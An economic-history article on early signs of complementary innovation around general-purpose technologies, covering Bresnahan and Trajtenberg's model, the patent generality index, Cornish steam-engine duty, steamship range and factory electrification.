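# Early warning signs of complementary innovations around general-purpose technologies

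## What complementary innovations are and what counts as an early sign

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. All three raised productivity mainly through innovations that built on them, such as rearranged factories and payroll programs, which often arrived decades after the first machine.

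*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) brought the term "general-purpose technology" into economics and gave it three traits. The technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries buy it as an input because it performs a generic function. The steam engine and the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, and electronics provides binary logic. The technology also has room for long improvement, so its function keeps getting cheaper and better. The third trait, innovational complementarity, is that research in the industries that use the technology becomes more productive as the technology improves. Wide use is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Few people watching someone sew or polish by hand would have thought of the job as rotary motion, and few would have described the fuel mixture in a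 car engine as a computing problem.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have each of these traits to some extent, so general-purpose technologies are those at the high end of a scale. For growth, the important difference is how long the effect lasts. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while firms are adopting it, and the effect fades when the market is saturated. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, describe how each improvement in the core of a general-purpose technology renews the cycle of adoption and invention.

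A complementary innovation is a later invention, product or way of organising work that depends on a general-purpose technology and makes it more valuable. Baily and colleagues include new products, better processes and business reorganisation. Infrastructure can also be a complement. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a short entry in the US government's science statistics, gives the example of road networks and cars. Users do much of this inventing as they fit the technology to their own work. This co-invention, as economists call it, is costly and can fail. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, those without a large local pool of health-IT workers had substantially higher costs and little benefit.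 Many complementary innovations that appear in one period and spread across several industries make up a complementary wave.

### Why each side waits for the other

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explain the timing with a model of two parties, the producer of the general-purpose technology and the industries that use it. Write z for the quality of the technology, w for its price, and T for the technological level of one using industry. That industry chooses the T that maximises

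π(w, z, T) − C(T),

where π is its gross return and C(T) is the research spending needed to reach T. Innovational complementarity is the assumption that an extra dollar of the industry's own research earns more when z is higher (in calculus, that the cross-derivative of π in z and T is positive). A better core technology therefore makes user inventions pay. The producer, for its part, earns a margin of w − c on each unit, where c is the unit cost, and it sells more units when its customers have better products of their own. More user inventions therefore make it pay to improve the core.

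The same feedback can also keep investment low. If the core technology is poor, users invest little, and the resulting small market gives the producer no reason to improve the core. The model typically has more than one equilibrium, and an economy can settle in one with low investment. Even the best equilibrium that separate firms reach through ordinary buying and selling has a weaker core technology, less research by users and possibly fewer using industries than a planner would choose.

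Pricing cannot fix this. If the producer charges only its unit cost, users have the right incentive to invent, but the producer has no money for research. Any higher price gives the producer a return but weakens the users' incentive. The industries that use the technology also depend on one another. When one buys more, it helps pay for the next improvement, which benefits the others, but it doesn't take their benefit into account. A single large buyer can start this cycle of purchases and improvements. The US Defense Department may have done so for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s by paying for components well beyond what the industry could then make and carrying part of the risk.

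Poor foresight slows progress further. In a second version of the model, the two sides move in turn. When each side can foresee less of the other's next step, both take smaller steps and stop at a lower level. The paper's example is a personal-computer maker in the early 1990s. It knew roughly when Intel's next processor was due and how fast it would be, so it could do some of its design work in advance. The rest had to wait until its engineers could test the actual chip.

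Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, goes back a step, to inventors who do not know that the other side exists. Suppose that invention A costs r and is worth V(A) by itself. Combined with some invention B from another industry it creates an additional value V(A,B), of which A's inventor receives a share λ. If that inventor puts the probability of finding a suitable B at k, the expected gain from going ahead is

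V(A) − r + λ · k · V(A,B).

Suppose two complementary inventions, A and B, each cost 10 and are worth 8 alone, and having both creates a further 10, which the two inventors split evenly. Together the inventions would return 26 on an outlay of 20. But if each inventor thinks the other invention has only a one-in-five chance of appearing (k = 0.2), each expects a net return of 8 − 10 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 10) = −1 and does not invest. The project becomes worthwhile only when k exceeds 0.4. Stronger patent rights help little while k is near zero, because they increase the inventor's share of a gain the inventor hardly expects. Once A is on the market, B's inventor can inspect it, so k is close to 1 and the expected net return is about 8 − 10 + 5 = 3.

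A general-purpose technology often reaches the market through a use of modest value. The first electronic computers did scientific and military calculations, such as artillery tables, for people who understood both the problem and the machine. IBM was already in the business of processing company records in the 1930s, but it put its research overwhelmingly into mechanical and electromechanical equipment and took up the computer as a business machine only after about 1951. Bresnahan calls this order an inversion, since the more valuable use came second. After an inversion, many inventors can see a working product and act without a central plan, and invention accelerates. Complementary innovations therefore tend to arrive late and then together, because one visible product reduces uncertainty for several industries at once and each new group of customers helps to pay for the next improvement.

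The account fits its cases well, but Bresnahan drew all of them from computing and acknowledges that he looked for scarce knowledge where he expected to find it. In his counter-examples, the founders of the minicomputer and smartphone industries could see the overlap between what was feasible and what buyers wanted, so they did not need the detour. A long wait is therefore common but not universal.

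### Five places to look

An early sign is a measurable change that appeared, in data available at the time, before a wave of complementary innovations. Its lead time is the number of years between the sign becoming visible and the wave. General enthusiasm does not qualify. In the computer's first years, many people forecast that it would be useful for everything, but Bresnahan observes that such forecasts differ from knowledge specific enough to direct investment. Better candidates are cases where somebody has already changed a price, committed money or altered a routine.

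The most accessible early sign is the price of the input, such as the cost of a unit of mechanical power, electricity or computing. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, more industries find the technology worth buying as its price falls and its quality rises, so a sustained fall in price should come before the inventions of the industries it draws in. A cheap input makes co-invention affordable but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

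Patenting may rise early because inventors usually file before they sell. The patents that matter most here are for crossover inventions, which use one industry's technology in another, such as an electrically driven loom. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, reasoned that the fields building on a general-purpose technology should show a burst of patenting, and in late twentieth-century American data they found it mostly around computing. They also warn that firms patent for other reasons. From the mid-1980s, some large semiconductor companies built up patent portfolios to fend off lawsuits and bargain over licences. Such patents raise the count whether or not anyone has found a new use for the technology.

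Intermediate goods, which firms buy as inputs to other products, are a third candidate. A small electric motor or a microprocessor, for example, spares each user the work of adapting the raw technology. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1998) models an economy in which a new general-purpose technology speeds growth only after enough compatible inputs exist. Until then, output and productivity grow slowly or decline. If the model is right, the range of components on sale should widen during the years when measured growth is weakest.

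New firms and their backers commit money before there is revenue to measure, and new firms have no old plant or habits to protect. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that firms joined and left the US stock market at higher rates during both electrification and the spread of information technology, and that new firms invested more relative to established ones. Because they compared whole eras with other periods, their findings show that finance and turnover accompany these technologies, but not that they come first. Many investors can also make the same mistake at the same time.

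Changes in how work is organised are closest to the source of the productivity gains. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which firms that bought information technology took several years to see productivity benefits, a delay the researchers attributed to the difficulty of developing new processes. During that delay, firms are already rewriting jobs, moving equipment and training people, so these changes come before the change in output. They are also the hardest of the five to observe, because much of their cost is intangible investment in software, training, data and reorganisation, a good deal of which national accounts leave out.

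This list is somewhat circular, because a rearranged factory or a new motor is itself a complementary innovation. The first instances can still be early signs of a wider wave if one counts them while they are limited to a few firms or a single industry, and dates the wave from their spread across several industries.

### What a sign must do to count

A candidate early sign counts only if it was visible in the data available at the time, came before the wave of complementary innovations, and was less common where no wave followed.

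The condition of visibility rules out many of the best series, because historians assembled them long after the event. A nineteenth-century mill owner could look up the price of coal but not the year-by-year growth of American output per hour for 1874 to 1889, which Jovanovic and Rousseau obtained by interpolating between decade averages. They also put the start of the electrical era at 1894, when electricity supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median industry, by linear interpolation between estimates for 1890 and 1900 that were made in 1964. Reconstructed figures like these are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but they don't show that an observer could have acted on it. Some series fall in between, because clerks recorded the facts at the time but nobody added them up until later.

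Showing that a sign precedes a wave of complementary innovations requires dating the wave independently of the sign. If a surge in patents serves as both the date of the wave and the sign, the lead time is zero by construction. Lead times must also be long enough to use and regular enough to be informative. A price that falls for fifty years precedes almost everything, so its fall does not indicate when a wave will start.

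Of the conditions for an early sign, histories of successful inventions most often skip the comparison with technologies that disappointed. That comparison reveals false alarms, which are early signs that no wave of complementary innovations followed. Suppose that 3 of 30 promising technologies go on to produce waves, and that a sign appeared before all 3 but also in 9 of the 27 disappointments. The sign would look perfect to someone who studied only the successes, yet only 3 of the 12 technologies that showed it produced a wave. Seeing the sign should therefore raise one's estimate from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, which is useful but far from a forecast. The real numbers are smaller, and because economic history offers only a handful of general-purpose technologies, a single clear false alarm can discredit a sign more firmly than three successes can establish it.

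### The generality index, worked once

Counting patents shows how much invention is going on and leaves open whether it is spreading. For that, economists use the citations that later patents make to earlier ones. The generality index of a patent is one minus the sum of the squared shares of its later citations across technical fields:

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is the share of citations that come from field j. Take a patent with ten later citations, five from one field, three from a second and two from a third. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so G = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If all ten had come from one field, G would be zero.

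The index comes out too low when a patent has few citations, because a field that supplies one citation in fifty will usually be missing from a sample of ten. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this bias by multiplying G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. Here that gives 0.62 × 10/9, or about 0.69. The average was about 0.53 in their sample of ordinary US patents with at least two citations, and about 0.64 among the 780 most heavily cited. The corrected index is still noisy when citations are few, since a patent with two citations can score only 0 or, if they come from different fields, 1.

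The result also depends on how the classifiers divided the fields, because the formula treats all fields as equally far apart. If the first two fields in the example were really branches of one field, the shares would be 0.8 and 0.2 and the index would drop to 0.32, or 0.36 after correction. The US patent system divided organic chemistry among several classes that amount to one large field, which made chemical patents look more general than they were.

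Timing is the greater difficulty. A patent receives only a little over half of its eventual citations in the first six years after application, and a generality index computed sooner cannot reflect industries that have yet to adopt the technology. In Hall and Trajtenberg's data, average generality fell steeply for patents filed from about 1993, but only because the records ended in 2002, before many of the later citations had arrived. An observer can count crossover patents as the patent office publishes them, but has to wait most of a decade to learn how general they were.

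## Steam engines: falling coal use from Cornish mines to ocean ships, 1800–1890

Coal burned per unit of work is one of the best documented early signs for any general-purpose technology. Engineers were measuring it in the eighteenth century, and mines in Cornwall, in south-west England, published it monthly from 1811. As the figure fell, steam became worth using in textile mills and then, until about 1890, on longer and longer ocean routes.

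### Duty and the Cornish reports

Engineers measured a pumping engine's fuel economy by its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Thomas Newcomen's engine, introduced in 1712, had a low duty because every stroke heated and then cooled the cylinder. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) gives about 7 million for engines of this kind. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which kept the cylinder hot. His design eventually reached 26 million, according to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001), but engines in daily service did worse. Pole lists an average of 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793 and 15.8 million for a somewhat larger group in 1798.

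Coal mines had cheap fuel on site and could tolerate an inefficient engine, but the Cornish copper and tin mines had to buy coal shipped from Wales, so Cornwall became the first important market for Watt's design. Between 1777 and 1801, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton erected 49 pumping engines there. They charged a yearly royalty of one-third of what a mine saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine, so both sides had to agree on a duty (the work done per unit of coal) to calculate the payment. The baseline left out improvements by the engineer John Smeaton that had raised the old engine's duty by 40 to 50 per cent, and the miners later complained about it.

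Boulton and Watt also refused to license the patent to local engineers. This held back Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed the first compound engine in 1781. A compound engine uses the same steam in two cylinders, one after the other. Some mines put up unlicensed engines, but the courts upheld the patent in 1799. It expired in 1800, and Cornish orders to Boulton and Watt stopped.

For the next decade the mine owners, now free of royalties, neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish a monthly journal giving the design, operation and duty of each engine, and appointed a respected colleague, Joel Lean, to compile it. They wanted the best methods to spread and the engineers in charge of different engines to compete. The journal, known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, continued until 1904.

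Nuvolari treats Cornwall as a case of collective invention, the economist Robert Allen's term for rival firms freely sharing technical information and building on one another's designs. Theory offered little guidance at the time, so engineers learned mainly by comparing existing engines, and pooled results made those comparisons much more useful. Investors also had reason to support sharing, because they usually owned stakes in several mines and cared about the efficiency of the whole district. Engineers worked on one-off commissions, and a good published duty (the work an engine did per bushel of coal) advertised their skill.

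It is hard to tell how much the sharing itself contributed. Publication began around 1812, when the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of what became the standard Cornish type. The duty figures also rose fastest while copper mining was expanding and mines were buying new engines.

### High pressure and expansion

Watt's engines used steam at low pressure. The Cornish engineers raised the pressure and used the steam "expansively", closing the inlet valve early in the stroke and letting the steam already in the cylinder push the piston the rest of the way.

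Letting steam expand in the cylinder gets more work from it, as a simplified calculation shows. If steam enters for only the first third of the stroke, and its pressure then falls in proportion as its volume grows, each unit of steam does 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1, times as much work as it would without expansion. This ignores heat losses and the resistance on the other side of the piston. But the average pressure over the stroke is only about 70 per cent of the starting pressure, so an engine of the same size needs a starting pressure about 1.4 times as high to do the same work per stroke. Expansion therefore works best with high-pressure steam, which requires stronger boilers.

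Pole attributed the progress after 1821 to higher pressures, earlier cut-off of the steam, larger boiler surfaces, less friction in the pumps and great care to prevent heat loss. The changes were so gradual that he found it hard to say who had made each one. Together, these improvements raised the average duty from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million.

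Duty can be converted into pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the unit that engineers used for mills and ships. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour, so

coal per horsepower-hour = 1.98 million × weight of a bushel ÷ duty.

Sources disagree about the weight of a bushel of coal. Nuvolari puts it at 84 pounds, while the accounts of one Cornish mine for 1814–15 use 94. With a 94-pound bushel, a duty of 28 million equals 6.6 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and 50 million equals 3.7 pounds. With an 84-pound bushel, the figures are 5.9 and 3.3. The heavier bushel is probably right for Cornwall, because it puts the 1798 average for Watt's engines at 11.8 pounds, close to the 12.5 pounds that Crafts (2003) gives for the Watt engine in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*.

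On the same basis, a duty of 100 million means about 1.9 pounds. The best Cornish engines had reached that level by the early 1840s, some two decades before ocean steamers came near it. The comparison understates the Cornish lead, because duty counts only the work done in lifting water, whereas ship engineers usually measured power inside the cylinder, before losses to friction.

### Why the mills waited

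Textile mills did not follow Cornwall for about thirty years. Crafts estimates the annual cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire cotton mill at £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, although Cornish engines improved greatly over that period. Someone tracking only the cost of power in the main manufacturing district would have concluded that steam technology had stalled.

Price is part of the explanation. The high-pressure engine cost more to buy, so a mill saved money by switching only if coal was expensive enough. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that in about 1835 switching was profitable when coal cost more than roughly 12 shillings a ton. Coal in the northern textile districts had been cheaper than that since the early 1820s.

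By 1841 high-pressure compound engines had become worth their extra cost. Benjamin Hick, an engine-maker in Bolton, offered a 40-horsepower low-pressure engine that burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and a high-pressure compound that burned 5. Including interest and depreciation, the compound cost about £0.88 more per horsepower each year. Over 3,800 working hours it saved about 15 tons of coal per horsepower, so it paid for itself if coal cost more than about 1 shilling 2 pence a ton. Even poor-quality coal cost more than that at the pit. Von Tunzelmann probably overestimated the price of high-pressure boilers, which exaggerates the change between the two dates, but by the early 1840s the compound's advantage was clear.

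The engine also had to change. Expanding steam pushes hard at the start of the stroke and weakly at the end, which does little harm in a mine pump but can break the thread in a spinning mill. Compounding made the push more even but used some extra fuel.

Many engineers also did not believe the Cornish figures. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes a heated dispute about them in the *Mechanic's Magazine* in 1836. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, although the best Cornish engines were already well above it. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended the methods of the Lancashire engineers, dismissed the numbers as "gross exaggerations". The Cornish figures were an accurate early sign, published and regularly updated, but experts rejected them because they contradicted an incorrect theory.

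Saving coal mattered less in the development of railways. A locomotive has to carry its own engine, so designers wanted the most power for a given weight, which high-pressure steam also provided. Trevithick ran a locomotive on rails in 1804, eight years before his Cornish pumping engine. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, when most mills still used low pressure, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Coal use per horsepower-hour alone would have given no reason to expect railways before efficient mills.

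### Coal against cargo

On ships, coal cost money and took up space that could have carried paying cargo, so steamers started on short crossings. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, dates the Dublin–Holyhead service to 1820 and the first Atlantic crossings to 1838. A steamer had already reached Calcutta in 1827, but at a loss.

A simple example shows how coal use limited the length of a route. Take a steamer that can load 2,000 tons of coal and cargo together, with an engine of 1,000 horsepower and a speed of 9 knots. If the engine burns *c* pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the ship uses

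*b* = (*c* × 1,000) ÷ (9 × 2,240) tons of coal per nautical mile.

If the steamer can match a sailing ship's freight rate with coal taking up to 30 per cent of its load, its longest competitive voyage without refuelling is 0.3 × 2,000 ÷ *b* miles.

| Coal per horsepower-hour | Coal for 3,000 miles | Share of load | Longest competitive voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 lb | 699 tons | 35% | about 2,600 miles |
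| 4 lb | 595 tons | 30% | about 3,000 miles |
| 3 lb | 446 tons | 22% | about 4,000 miles |
| 2 lb | 298 tons | 15% | about 6,000 miles |

The top rate is that of the first Cunard liners on the Atlantic, according to GG Archives' *The Compound Steamship Engine*. The 30 per cent limit is an assumption, but it has some support. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* estimates that a steamer built in 1855 needed about 40 per cent of its cargo space for coal to cross the Atlantic, and lost money on the crossing. A different limit would change every distance in the last column, but halving coal use would still double the range. In practice the gain was larger, because a ship that burned less coal also spent less on it, and so could afford to give up more of its cargo space to coal.

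The steamer's great advantage was speed. *From Sail to Steam* (Galofré-Vilà, Bogart and Álvarez-Palau, 2025) uses nearly 70,000 voyages to Barcelona between 1795 and 1915 and finds that steam cut travel time by 61 to 70 per cent. A faster ship makes more trips with the same hull and crew, and the paper estimates that without this advantage a steamer's total costs would have more than doubled. The lower figure, 61 per cent, corrects for owners choosing where to use steam. The correction relies on the fact that steamers moved onto longer routes as engines improved.

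### The compound engine at sea

Marine engineers roughly halved coal use with the compound engine. Steam expands first in a small high-pressure cylinder and then in a larger low-pressure one, so the temperature in each changes less during the stroke and the steam loses less heat to the metal. Sea History (1992) reports that simple marine engines worked at about 20 pounds per square inch and burned over 4 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while compound engines worked at 60 pounds per square inch and burned 2 pounds of coal or less.

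Hornblower used two cylinders in 1781 and Arthur Woolf patented a compound engine in 1804, but the Scottish shipbuilder John Elder developed the marine version only in the early 1850s. Before then, ships' boilers ran on salt water at very low pressure, where compounding gains little. *Shipping, Technological Change* credits the surface condenser with allowing much higher pressures, because it let ships reuse fresh water and so avoid corrosive brine. Even then, most owners waited. According to GG Archives' *The Compound Engine and Twin-Screw Steamers* (1901), the advantages became obvious only from 1865, in the ships that Alfred Holt of Liverpool ran to China.

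The dates when steam took over each route fit the example fairly well. Yrjö Kaukiainen's *Coal and Canvas* (2004) reports that in 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete for bulk cargo was the Mediterranean fruit trade, about 3,000 miles, the distance in the table for 4 pounds of coal. According to *The Geography of Transport Systems*, steam services became cost-effective across the Atlantic in the 1860s, to South Asia in the 1870s, and to Singapore and Hong Kong in the 1890s. Bombay is a little over 6,000 miles from London through the Suez Canal, about the limit at 2 pounds. Singapore, about 8,000 miles away, would need about 1.5 pounds.

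Steamships took over the Indian routes because of the Suez Canal as well as better engines. The canal opened in November 1869 and roughly halved the distance from Britain to India, and sailing ships could not use it. Without it, a voyage to Bombay was more than 10,000 miles, well out of range in the example even at 2 pounds. Construction had been public knowledge for ten years, so an observer could have considered the canal along with falling coal use. A forecast based on coal use alone would have given too late a date for India.

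The value of the cargo also mattered. Merchants paid extra for the first tea of the season, and Holt's steamers were trading to China before the canal opened. Mail and passengers had supported Atlantic steamers since the 1840s for the same reason. Low-value goods switched to steam last, and Kaukiainen estimates that steamers needed about a quarter of a century from the mid-1860s to take over the bulk trades.

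Refuelling on the way weakens the effect of distance on a steamer's costs. Kaukiainen quotes estimates by the economic historian Knick Harley that in the early 1870s it cost a steamer £100 to carry a million ton-miles of cargo on a 1,000-mile voyage and £114 on a 10,000-mile one. This rise is much smaller than the single-load example implies, probably because ships bought coal along the route and longer trips spread the cost of time in port. Sailing ships supplied many of the coaling stations, so for a time the growth of steam created work for them. *The Collier Problem*, an article in the maritime journal *Mainsheet*, cites a claim that the P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamships with coal.

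Ports also had to adapt. Barcelona approved a plan for a larger harbour in 1860, but political turmoil delayed it until local merchants and industrialists gained a share in running the port in 1869. The new board issued bonds and removed nearly 2 million cubic metres of sediment between 1870 and 1875, which opened the harbour to large ocean-going steamers. This complementary investment came about twenty years after the marine compound engine.

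### Cheap steel

Lower coal use explains less of the fall in ocean freight rates after about 1870. Hatton (2026), in *Explaining Divergence in Ocean Freight Rates and Passenger Fares, 1863–1913*, reports that freight rates fell by about half between the early 1870s and the early 1910s. He reproduces earlier estimates for four routes from Britain that divide the decline into changes in the prices of ships, coal and labour, and a remainder that measures productivity. On the route to eastern North America, rates fell by 2.05 per cent a year, with cheaper ships accounting for 0.57 percentage points and productivity for 1.23.

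Within the productivity figure, larger ships contributed 0.36 points and greater carrying capacity for a given tonnage contributed 0.39. The gain in capacity came largely from builders changing from iron to steel. Lower daily coal consumption added only 0.01. That figure understates the engines' contribution, because a more efficient engine leaves more room for cargo, and the calculation seems to count this gain under ship size or capacity. Even so, by the 1870s an observer would have learned more about future freight rates from the price of ships and steel than from another small fall in coal use.

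### When steam raised productivity

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He added the growth of steam power per worker, weighted by the share of national income that steam equipment earned, to the saving from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output, which is about 0.05 per cent a year over forty years.

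| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing before 1830 because so little steam power was in use. It did not equal water as a source of industrial power until that year, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. By 1870 steam supplied about 2.1 million horsepower and water 230,000. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version, places the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The 2003 paper gives a lag of about eighty years. Both lags fit a peak in 1850–70, since Watt's patent dates from 1769.

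The method leaves out complementary innovations in the industries that used steam. Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the major textile machines for other power sources. Afterwards they may have been substantial. He cites work by Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg on the American Corliss engine, whose improved valves gave smoother power and saved fuel. They credit the engine with helping factories to concentrate in large cities. Including such effects would strengthen the conclusion that the main gains came after 1850. The 2003 estimates also leave out steamships. According to Hatton, the 2004 version has shipping productivity growing by 1.6 per cent a year in both 1850–70 and 1870–1910, so the real decline after 1870 was probably milder than the table shows. Factories began replacing steam with electric motors only towards the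 end of that period.

Cornish duty, the most closely watched measure of steam efficiency, stopped rising in the late 1840s and then slowly declined, as mines grew deeper and copper mining entered a recession. Steam's contribution to national growth peaked during this decline, so duty did not signal when it would peak.

### What the patents showed

Patent counts would have been a misleading guide to Cornish progress in steam engines. Nuvolari sorted British steam-engine patents by the inventor's address. Cornwall had 9.38 per cent of the patents from 1698 to 1812, more than any other area except London and its surroundings. Its share fell to 0.89 per cent from 1813 to 1852, when Cornish engineers were building the most efficient engines in the world.

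The engineers had largely stopped patenting. Trevithick did not patent his 1812 pumping engine. Woolf had patented four inventions while working in London, but after returning to Cornwall he did not patent his improved steam valve of 1823. Samuel Grose also left his 1826 insulation system unpatented, although a colleague had advised him to patent it. Mine owners disliked patented designs, and most waited for the patent on Woolf's compound engine to expire in 1818 before installing one. A compound engine that James Sims patented in 1841 sold poorly, even though the first one built ranked second in Lean's reports.

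Patents can show how invention spread between industries. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, studied British patents from 1700 to 1849 and French ones from 1791 to 1844. Early patents have no citations, so the generality index cannot be calculated for them. Instead, the researchers measured how often inventors who patented in one field later patented in another, and took this as a sign that knowledge flowed between the two. On American patents from 1970 to 2014, their method and the usual citation method gave very similar results.

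They then looked at major inventions that arrived without clear precedent. In the ten years after each invention, patenting rose in the fields that drew on the invention's field but not in the fields that supplied it, which makes a general boom in patenting a less likely explanation. Steam engines were by far the largest source of Britain's advantage over France in this network. They estimate that inventors' choice of fields explains about half of the gap in industrial growth between the two countries.

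These findings suggest that crossover patents can appear within a decade of a major invention, long before the gains reach national output. People at the time would have had difficulty seeing this sign, because Rosenberger and colleagues used statistical methods that nobody had in 1830, and the chronological index of British patents that Nuvolari used appeared only in 1854. Patent records also leave out inventions shared openly without a patent, though Rosenberger and colleagues found the same patterns among unpatented exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851.

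### Dates of the sign and the wave

The lead time depends on which coal figure is treated as the early warning sign. Lean's first reports appeared in 1811, and Elder's marine compound engine dates from about 1853.

| Where steam took over or had its main effect | Date | Years after Lean's first reports | Years after the marine compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure engines in textile mills | 1840s | about 30–40 | – |
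| Peak contribution to British growth | 1850–70 | about 40–60 | – |
| Atlantic cargo | 1860s | about 50–60 | about 10–15 |
| South Asia | 1870s | about 60–70 | about 15–25 |
| Singapore and Hong Kong | by the 1890s | about 80 | about 40 |

The Cornish reports meet two of the conditions for an early sign because they were public and came before the wave. But a lead time of 30 to 80 years gives little help with timing. The reports showed that an engine could do far more work per ton of coal, but not when a mill or a ship could use such an engine. Coal use at sea was much more informative. By 1865 a shipowner who knew an engine's coal consumption, the ship's capacity and the freight rates of sailing ships could estimate which routes steam would take next.

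## Electric motors in factories and homes, 1890–1930

American factories first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1929 motors made up 78 per cent of the capacity that drove their machines. Manufacturing productivity grew slowly until after the First World War, then surged in the 1920s. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. In his account, a factory gained little by exchanging a steam engine for a motor, and the large gains came only after manufacturers redesigned their plants around electricity.

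### From one engine to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The whole network turned all day however few machines were working, and friction used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Fire could spread through the holes where belts passed between floors.

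The earliest electric factories kept their existing layout and put a motor where the engine had been. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The owners used electricity to bring in cheap water power from a dam upriver and changed nothing on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some manufacturers cut the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Under this system, called group drive, a manager could stop one department while the rest kept running. A safe-maker in Massachusetts estimated that the system cut its coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block,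 a layout poorly suited to belts from a central shaft.

The last stage, unit drive, put a motor on every machine. Most engineers in the 1890s opposed it except for the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak demand, whereas a motor shared by twenty machines could be smaller than their combined peak because some would be idle.

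Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved shorter distances between steps. They could build lighter, single-storey factories, because the building no longer had to support the shafts. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and skylights and lamps could go where the belts had been. Machines kept a steadier speed because no belt slipped, and a firm could add a department without rehanging its shafts. After the US Government Printing Office changed over, it fitted forty more presses into the same building.

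### Why savings on power were a poor guide

Unit drive saved electricity. In a test at the Printing Office, thirteen presses on a shared shaft used 0.553 watt-hours per impression, against 0.485 with separate motors. When only five presses were running, the shared shaft used more than 0.83 and the separate motors still used 0.485. But Devine reports that energy for driving machines usually made up only about half a per cent to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so saving electricity could do little to reduce a typical manufacturer's total costs.

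The gains in output were much larger. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, reported that factories often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. A 20 per cent rise cuts the labour and capital cost of each unit by about a sixth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and firms whose conversions failed had less reason to describe their results. Still, the reports appeared in print almost twenty years before the surge in national productivity.

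### Why firms with working plant waited

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow spread of electric motors in factories largely to existing factories that still worked well enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shaft-driven factory spends $60 on labour and $30 on other running costs to make a batch of goods, while an electrified one spends $45 and $30. Building a new factory of either kind adds $20 a batch in interest and depreciation, but an old factory is already paid for. A firm building from scratch chooses electricity, at $95 a batch against $110. The owner of an old shaft-driven factory can make a batch for $90, so he keeps the shafts. If wages then rise by half, a batch costs $120 in the old factory and $117.50 in a new electric one, so replacing the old factory saves money.

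The available machinery also held firms back. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built machines to run from a belt, and unit drive only slightly improved the performance of some of these machines. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 per cent of their range for individual motors, but a textbook of 1928 still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Co-invention fell to the toolmakers, an intermediate industry, because every factory needed tools designed for motors and few could design their own.

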